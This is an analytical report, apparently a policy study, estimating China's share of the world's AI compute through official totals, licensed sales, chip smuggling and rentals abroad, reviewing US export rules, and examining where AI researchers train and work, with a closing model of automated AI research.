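Chinese officials publish national totals that seem more useful because they measure computing speed. The broadest total includes general-purpose servers and supercomputers. A narrower one, "intelligent computing power", covers only equipment suited to AI. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), set targets for 2023 to 2025 and called for more supercomputing and intelligent computing.

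| Date | Intelligent computing power (exaFLOPS) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) |
| June 2025 | 788 | Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | China Daily (2026) |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) |

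All four figures come from the industry ministry. Taken at face value, they mean that China increased its AI compute almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, which is not credible. The ministry probably changed the number format it uses to measure compute. The 90 exaFLOPS were part of a total of 280, and the national target for that total was 300 in 2025. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, says the target uses 32-bit numbers. AI chips calculate several times faster with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about 15 times faster. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit could therefore produce a huge increase in the reported figure even if China had added no chips.

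Later totals often appear without a format. China Daily, for example, explained an exaFLOPS only as a quintillion floating-point operations per second. The choice makes an enormous difference to the 1,590 exaFLOPS reported for 2025:

| If the total uses | An H100's speed (trillion operations per second) | The total equals |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 67 | 23.7 million H100s |
| 16-bit numbers | 989 | 1.6 million H100s |
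| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 0.8 million H100s |

Under the 32-bit reading, China would have more compute than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide. The 16-bit reading fits other evidence best. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese production and estimated that the country had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, with wide error bars. Another agency, the National Data Bureau, uses 16-bit numbers for its July 2026 total, according to the news item *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*. That total, 2,450 exaFLOPS, would equal about 2.5 million H100s.

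Even on the 16-bit reading, the official series is hard to reconcile with chip sales. It implies that China added about 800,000 H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025, when estimates of Huawei's output for the whole year were only 530,000. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling, chips bought earlier and changes in what local officials report could each account for some of the difference. The official totals are a rough check on the size of China's stock, but a poor guide to its growth. They also can't be compared with the 300 exaFLOPS target. If they were, China would seem to have exceeded the target fivefold with its AI chips alone.

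### Europe and other middle powers

Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. Using a list of known and announced European sites of at least 10 megawatts, the forecast projects that they will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If that grows 2.2-fold during the year, which is the current rate according to Europe 2031, Europe's 2 gigawatts would be only 3 per cent of the total, so its share may still be falling. Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries.

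Europe's weakness is specific to AI. Everlyn and colleagues put the combined capacity of all kinds of data centres in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 14 gigawatts, around an eighth of the world total. Britain, Germany and Japan were once important in public supercomputing, but Pilz and colleagues found that they now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. American companies built most of the new AI supercomputers, mainly in the United States.

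Europe 2031 lists announced projects of at least a gigawatt in six middle powers outside Europe: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. The largest, in the Emirates, would have 5 gigawatts, several times the power of Colossus 2. Many of these projects may shrink or never open. But if even one of the largest goes ahead, its host country will have a site that an agreement on training limits could hardly leave out, whoever owns the chips.

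## How Chinese developers obtain American chips: licensed sales, smuggling and rented computing

Chinese developers get American AI chips mainly by buying those that the US government lets Nvidia and AMD sell to China, buying restricted chips from smugglers, or renting chips located abroad. ChinaTalk estimated that China had acquired about 460,000 H100-equivalents through legal purchases and 452,000 through smuggling, and that Chinese companies could rent about a million more abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Renting is probably the largest of the three channels, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

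### Licensed sales

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable, because it rests mainly on company accounts. Its 90 per cent interval is 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the total. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running finished models). China's legal purchases are therefore more useful for inference than the total suggests.

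The US government began to allow stronger chips in January 2026. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case for the H200 and chips of similar strength. The rule sets its limit in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

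H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The limit is 21,000 TPP, about a third above the H200, and a second limit applies to memory speed. Exporters have to show that sales to China will not delay any American order. They can send China at most one chip of a given model for every two they ship to users in the United States. An American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States, so chips packaged in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. A customs-based count would wrongly include these chips in the American total unless it subtracted the exports.

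Few of these sales seem to have gone through. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres. At $25,000 a chip, the price implied by two H100 smuggling cases, that would be just under 100,000 H200s, or about a sixth of the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia sold most of those in earlier quarters, some came by another route, or the Hong Kong report was wrong.

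Nvidia then stopped shipping to China and left the country out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. China had already been limiting imports. It restricted purchases of the H20 after the United States lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025, and later withheld approval for large-scale imports of the H200. Part of the compute gap in 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice, which complicates the idea that Washington can offer chips in exchange for limits on AI.

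### The known smuggling cases

Reselling restricted American chips is legal inside China, and some dealers advertise them openly. The offence usually occurs earlier, when someone buys chips for a declared user in a third country and then sends them to China.

The largest known smuggling case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that several employees supplied $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which had far too little capacity to use them, and that brokers took most of them to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

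Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 were probably mostly Blackwell chips, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, but the shortfall doesn't prove that they did.

Epoch AI lists 10 other cases, and all 12 together come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. When Epoch AI published the list in April 2026, prosecutors had not proved the Supermicro allegations in court, and the Megaspeed figure came from investigative journalism.

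Even the smaller smuggling cases matter for an agreement. One involved about 10,000 H100s, enough to reach a training cap of 10²⁶ operations in five months. In another, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site where the buyer was supposed to install the servers. Epoch AI still includes the order in its list, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

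### Epoch AI's smuggling model

Epoch AI made two estimates of total chip smuggling, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

Epoch AI starts its diversion estimate with the 12 cases and reduces their total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. For example, it assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then cuts the total by a further 20 per cent, at the median, to account for reporting errors. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light. Its median for this rate is about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

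The detection rate has an enormous effect. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really did reach China:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

The full model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection could account for nearly all of the spread. Epoch AI chose the detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it puts detection at 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the number of smugglers who have never been caught remains unknown.

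The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumes each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The upper limit is higher for the months in 2025 when the United States banned the H20 and one large dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. Epoch AI then scales up the result because it thinks about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass the dealers.

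Multiplying the low ends of the two estimates gives fewer than 8,000 chips for 2024, while multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The model narrows this range by letting sales vary from dealer to dealer, so that a few big sellers offset many small ones. Its median for the whole period is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's final figure, a median of 660,000 with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, blends the two estimates. Diversion gets more weight because some of those cases include specific quantities. The blend is still closer to the resale estimate, although it has less weight, because of how Epoch AI combines the two. It simulates each total many times and averages the results in pairs. Both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging spreads these over more of the pairs, which raises the median.

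Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five cases appear in both estimates, and both depend on assumptions about which chips smugglers prefer, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which is more confident than its own diversion estimate, whose interval starts at 180,000.

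### How the estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk took this figure as its starting point and added its own estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compared the three:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
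| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The differences are larger in H100-equivalents than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in newer models. It puts Blackwell chips at about half of the 2025 total, which fits the Supermicro case and a Financial Times report that the Blackwell B200 was the most widely available model on the Chinese market.

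The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate closely on the CNAS method. The estimates are also sensitive to single news stories. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese customs records suggested about $3 billion of smuggling in 2024 and 2025. At the Supermicro case's ratio of compute to dollars, that would have bought about 170,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is well below Epoch AI's median, but it covers only one route and only declared servers.

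Nanos and colleagues of SemiAnalysis point to a much larger mismatch. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records going to China, because China registers where a server was made and Taiwan registers where it goes next. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The ratio is weak evidence of smuggling, since ordinary servers can legally take the same route. The prices are more suspicious, because servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider possible only if many contained AI chips. They estimate the value of this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

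SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the ratio of compute to power in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is far higher than Epoch AI's estimate, but the two may be compatible because SemiAnalysis's also covers most of 2026. If the $11 billion bought compute at the Supermicro rate, smugglers would have added about 620,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and adding Epoch AI's median for the previous years gives almost 1.3 million. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and outsiders cannot check the 1.5 gigawatts.

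### How far smuggling moves China's share

ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips provide a base to which the smuggled chips can be added:

460,000 legal + 904,000 domestic = 1,364,000, or 6.8 per cent of the world's 20 million

1,364,000 + 660,000 smuggled = 2,024,000, or 10.1 per cent

The world total stays the same because it already includes the smuggled chips. The base is higher than the 5 per cent in the ownership data, partly because ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

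With Epoch AI's median, China's share rises from about 7 to about 10 per cent, the same as the customs-based figure. The low end of the interval gives 8 per cent. Even at the high end, where smuggled chips would make up more than half of the AI compute in China, the country would have only 15 per cent of the world's.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than one would expect from their number. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how easily other engineers could fix faults. Many of the chips arrive in small lots. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, far too few to train a frontier model.

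### Chips made abroad for hidden customers

A Chinese chip designer that can't openly use TSMC could set up or buy a company in a third country and order through it. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI counts chips obtained this way separately. They would not appear in Nvidia's revenue or in the smuggling cases, which concern finished Nvidia products. Any that became part of a Huawei chip would count as Chinese production. If the US Commerce Department's low figure for Huawei's 2025 output covered only chips made entirely in China, Huawei's other chips that year contained foreign parts.

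American rules deal with this by presuming that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. Factories and packaging companies had several ways to do so, but in November 2026 BIS removed some of them for designers headquartered in certain countries. BIS also expects foreign factories to investigate whether a customer has direct or indirect Chinese owners. These measures suggest that BIS takes the risk seriously, but they don't show how many chips have reached China this way.

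### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could rent about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts with clusters known to serve Chinese companies, mostly in South-East Asia. Oracle operates the largest, in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, and Alibaba and Tencent also have projects in the region. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, based on tender documents and news reports, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. Only a few sites have confirmed chip counts. The four major American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese customers.

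Adding up all the channels gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the world total. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk says the two analysts did not compare results until they had finished. It gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

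At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more compute than all Chinese companies were known to own. With the estimated smuggled and rented chips included, Chinese companies together had more than OpenAI, but still less than half of the 6.1 million that the five leading American developers used. The Chinese total also includes compute for shopping sites, video apps and every other use of AI, so the gap between American and Chinese frontier developers is probably wider than these totals suggest.

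The second comparison is the national compute gap. If China could use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and Americans used all the rest, the gap in use would be about six to one. Other countries use some of those chips, so the true ratio must be lower. The two ends of ChinaTalk's interval give maximums of ten to one and three to one.

ChinaTalk argued that the delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad probably rules out large training runs on rented chips there. One reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right that the delay matters less, because most data traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing only has to send the data and instructions. Distance would matter much more if a developer tried to split one training run between China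 and Malaysia.

### The rule of November 2026

Under earlier American controls, a Chinese company needed a licence to put restricted chips in its own Malaysian data centre, which BIS would refuse by default, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese one. According to Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, the rule that closed most of this gap was largely a response to the Megaspeed affair. BIS issued the rule but attributes its text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

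The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public can still comment. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million TPP:

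12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training, because 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations. It applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be of little use for training a large model, but it could work for inference, where each site can run its own copy.

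The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

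Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which could matter a great deal for ByteDance. The exemption depends on how a company uses its chips, which is harder to check than where they are. Chips that recommend videos could train a language model at other times. Moving them to training would require a licence, but only an inspector who could see what the chips were running could be sure that the company had not done so.

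A separate part of the rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia could face such penalties if it turned away American inspectors.

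Companies reacted quickly to the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. Bresnick expects the rule to help American developers extend their lead. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it could still allow some of the rentals. The applications would also give it information about Chinese use of foreign data centres that ChinaTalk could only guess at.

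Some Chinese use of American chips remains legal. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, and its chips would count as American by location. Chinese developers also benefit from chips they neither own nor rent. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other companies can run copies. According to Bresnick, at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The compute they use counts as theirs, but it serves users the Chinese developer would otherwise need its own chips to serve.

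## Where AI researchers train, work and move

Chinese developers can find most of their researchers at home, though they get much of their best hardware from abroad. In 2025 China employed 37 per cent of the researchers at the best-known AI conference, nearly four times its share of the world's AI compute. The United States probably still employs more of the most accomplished researchers than any other country, but this lead is much smaller than its lead in chips and depends heavily on people who trained in China.

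### Samples of conference authors

The American think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, an AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. It covered the 2019 conference first, and then the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It treated these researchers as roughly the top 20 per cent in AI, and those with one of the few papers chosen for a talk as the top 2 per cent. It used the country of a person's first degree as their origin.

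For the top 20 per cent, MacroPolo drew random samples of 675 authors from 175 papers in 2019 and 867 authors from 186 papers in 2022. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The Economist later analysed the 2025 conference, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports the main results.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
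|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | – |
| Share of the Chinese-trained who work in China | 37% | – | nearly 70% |
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |

The changes between 2019 and 2022 are too large to be sampling error. The margin of error on a difference between two such samples is about 10 points, but the American share of employment fell by 17 points and the Chinese share rose by 17. The 2025 figures may not be strictly comparable, because The Economist did its own analysis.

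The American share can fall without American institutions losing researchers, because the field is growing. NeurIPS accepted almost four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the "top 20 per cent" is now a much larger group. If the papers are divided among countries in proportion to their authors, American institutions had about 840 in 2019 and 1,120 in 2022, a third more. Chinese institutions had about 160 in 2019, 750 in 2022 and almost 2,000 in 2025.

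Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions also kept most of their share of the field. In 2019, 56 per cent of Chinese-trained researchers were at American institutions, where they made up 16 per cent of all authors. In 2022, according to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?*, they were 38 per cent of the authors at American institutions, which again made them 16 per cent of all authors. In 2025 about 30 per cent of Chinese-trained researchers worked outside China, so those in the United States were at most 15 per cent of all authors. China was training a much larger part of the field than in 2019, and nearly all of the increase stayed in China.

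Nine of the ten universities that taught the most 2025 authors as undergraduates were Chinese, led by Tsinghua in Beijing. Tsinghua was also the most common current affiliation, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The affiliation data come from *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which covered every accepted paper. It counted each of an author's affiliations, so a professor who also works for a company appears under both.

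At a large AI conference in 2026, institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half of the papers and American institutions had about 32 per cent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua had 332 papers. Hong Kong's share was 7.7 per cent, so China's majority may depend on counting Hong Kong as part of China. MacroPolo's figures for China include Hong Kong.

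MacroPolo has since closed, and its archive site now offers an unreliable "version 3.0" of the tracker. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* is described there as using data from the 2025 conferences, but its listed source is NeurIPS 2024. It gives the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in China in 2019 as 16 per cent, while the figure in MacroPolo's own 2019 sample is 37 per cent. It also gives the share of top researchers who trained in China as 38 per cent, while the site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47 per cent. MacroPolo said in its closing notice that it would publish no new work on the site, so the new version is probably someone else's.

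### Researchers who had already moved

Conference samples draw a new group of researchers each time, so they can't show whether individuals leave. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

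This is a loss of only about 2 per cent a year. Because the sample is so small, the true share that left for China could be from about 5 to 18 per cent, but even the high end would not be an exodus. The result is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term.

Sheehan and Zhuang had reason to expect a worse result. From 2018, Chinese researchers faced long visa delays and a series of prosecutions, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Researchers also had far more opportunity to work on frontier models at Chinese companies and universities than in 2019.

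Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to start Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. A head count understates the group's importance because it gives Yang the same weight as a doctoral student with one accepted paper.

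The 87 per cent who stayed and the 70 per cent of Chinese-trained authors who now work in China come from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who had reached the United States by 2019. Most of the Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS in 2025 entered the field later, since there were more than six times as many of them as in 2019, judging by the number of papers. The American share can therefore shrink even if nearly everyone who moves to the United States stays, if most new researchers never move there.

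### Arrivals minus departures

The most dramatic figures on migration are Stanford HAI's falls of 89 per cent since 2017 and 80 per cent in a single year. The chart behind them shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall steeply even when arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive and 870 leave in one year, and 950 arrive and 924 leave the next. Arrivals have fallen by 5 per cent and departures have risen by 6 per cent, but net flow has dropped from 130 to 26, a fall of 80 per cent.

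The net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as they seem to be, the country gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so even the 2022 gain added less than 2 per cent to the total. The 2025 gain was tiny but still about five times that of Britain, which ranked second among the 21 countries covered.

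The data come from Zeki, a commercial company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. This is a far broader group than the authors at one conference. Zeki works from public career information, and its methods could distort the result in several ways:

- If someone has not updated a profile, Zeki assumes that they still live in the last known country. Recent moves are therefore the likeliest to be missing, which could exaggerate the fall in the latest year.
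- It assigns people to countries by their work history. A student who came for a doctorate and then took a first job in the United States may never appear as an arrival, although this is a common way in.
- It does not cover researchers in China, so it is a poor guide to movement between the two leading countries.

Another source suggests that arrivals fell by much less than 80 per cent. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) found that moves between countries in 2025 fell by 12 per cent among AI specialists and 19 per cent among researchers. An earlier edition, *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), found that the American share of all highly skilled movers rose by 2.4 percentage points in data to August 2025. Arrivals in the United States could have fallen by 80 per cent while worldwide moves fell so modestly only if AI researchers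 had behaved very differently from other skilled migrants. A smaller fall in arrivals combined with more departures is easier to believe.

There is some evidence that more AI professionals are leaving the United States. The European think tank Interface, in *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), tracked 1.6 million technical AI professionals between April 2024 and September 2025. For the first time in its data, more of them moved from the United States to Europe than the other way.

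Interface also found that the Chinese-trained share of the American AI workforce fell from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent over those 17 months, while the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6 to 19 per cent. The Chinese decline is hard to explain by people going home. If the workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-trained members would have had to leave in that time, compared with 13 per cent of Sheehan and Zhuang's group in six years. If none had left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38 per cent for their share to fall this far. Ordinary engineers may be more mobile than conference authors, and growth in Indian recruitment accounts for part of the change. Some of it may also come from errors in the data, because Interface relies on public profiles, which a language model sorted into categories with 80 per cent accuracy in a test on 100 people.

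### Visas, fees and recruitment

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. It stopped issuing several kinds of visa to nationals of certain countries and later added more countries. It also proposed fixed limits on how long foreign students may stay, which could end their option to work for up to 36 months after their studies. Arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 per cent in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26 per cent, according to Interface.

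The $100,000 fee matters least when leading developers recruit top researchers. A column carried by Magzter cites reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025, a thousand times the fee. But for a start-up or a university, the fee can exceed a junior researcher's annual pay. The rules therefore do more to reduce the supply of future elite researchers than to stop companies from hiring famous ones.

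A fall in the number of Chinese students starting American doctorates in AI takes years to affect the number of researchers working in the United States. Suppose 100 of these students started each year and 90 stayed after graduating. If 26 per cent fewer started and the same share stayed, the United States would gain 67 researchers a year instead of 90. But a doctorate takes around five years, so most of this loss would appear only after 2030, and a study of where current researchers work would not show it until then.

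China has been trying to attract people back with high salaries, research money and government incentives. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. American policy sometimes helped China. Interface attributes a 75 per cent increase in departures of scientists of Chinese descent to the China Initiative, an American programme launched in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage.

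Export controls keep chips out of China unless someone smuggles them in, but a researcher who is refused an American visa can still work for a Chinese developer. ITIF argues that each Chinese researcher who comes to the United States is one fewer for China. Some may later take valuable knowledge home, however, as Yang did. ITIF accepts that espionage is a real concern, but recommends better security at American institutions rather than keeping researchers out. This seems right on Sheehan and Zhuang's numbers, since the United States kept almost nine researchers for every one who went to China.

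### Elite jobs and large numbers

The United States employs a larger share of top AI researchers when "top" is defined more strictly. In 2022 it employed 42 per cent of the researchers in MacroPolo's top 20 per cent and 57 per cent of those in its top 2 per cent. China had trained 47 per cent of the larger group and 26 per cent of the smaller one, and it employed 28 per cent of the larger group and no more than about 12 per cent of the smaller.

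The elite figures have no sampling error, because MacroPolo looked up all 955 researchers whose papers were selected for talks in 2022. But they are a poor guide to trends, because NeurIPS selected 0.5 per cent of submitted papers for talks in 2019 and 1.8 per cent in 2022. Some of the fall in the American share of elite employment, from 65 to 57 per cent, may have come from this looser selection.

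At the other extreme are headcounts of everyone who publishes on AI. The research data company Digital Science found that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM. Counts of technical workers produce yet another ranking. Interface finds almost as many AI professionals in India as in the United States, and more than twice as many in Bengaluru as in any American city. But most of the Indian total consists of software and data workers and people who know something about AI. The United States has the most people who develop or apply deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models. (Interface's data do not cover China properly either.)

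China's larger pool of AI researchers starts in its universities. About 40 per cent of Chinese students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the Western proportion. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against around 30 per cent in the West, so many have not yet had time to reach the top of the field. Some of the American lead in employing elite researchers may reflect this difference in age, in which case the lead should narrow.

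American companies have been able to hire from this pool because they offer more money and more compute. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who stayed in the United States, 41 worked for companies, and more than half of those worked for seven large companies, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These four are also among the largest owners of AI chips. Eight of 12 early recruits to Meta's superintelligence laboratory had graduated from universities in mainland China, according to the column carried by Magzter.

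China can now build strong models without such people. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the DeepSeek model that surprised American developers in January 2025 as the work of a team educated entirely in China. Stanford HAI also found that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, although a paper with both Chinese and American authors counts for both countries. So the gap at the top has probably narrowed since MacroPolo's last survey.

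Every measure based on publications probably understates American talent at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how they train their most capable models, and people who work on secret projects publish less. The NeurIPS data include a doctoral student at Tsinghua with one accepted paper but may omit an engineer who manages Anthropic's largest training runs. No public study measures how that kind of experience is distributed, though it may matter more to the leading developers than conference papers do.

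### If AI systems do the research

Talent and compute are complements in most AI research today because researchers need chips to test their ideas. More compute makes a good researcher more valuable. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute, nearly $40 billion a year, someone who found a way to save 1 per cent of that would be worth almost $400 million a year. This helps to explain enormous signing bonuses, and why the countries and companies with the most chips can attract researchers trained elsewhere.

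Automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build their successors, could change this relationship. Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, but a developer can add AI researchers by running more copies of a model, so their number depends on compute.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a country's research output is the square root of its compute multiplied by its number of researchers. Doubling both then doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by 41 per cent. Give the United States seven times China's compute, and China one and a half times as many researchers:

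American output ÷ Chinese output = √(7 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.2

If AI systems did all the research, and each country used the same fraction of its chips to run them, the United States would also have seven times as many researchers:

American output ÷ Chinese output = √(7 × 7) = 7

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, China would lose its advantage in the number of researchers, and the gap in research would become as large as the gap in compute. Visa policy would matter much less, because a developer could rent more chips to replace a researcher who was refused entry.

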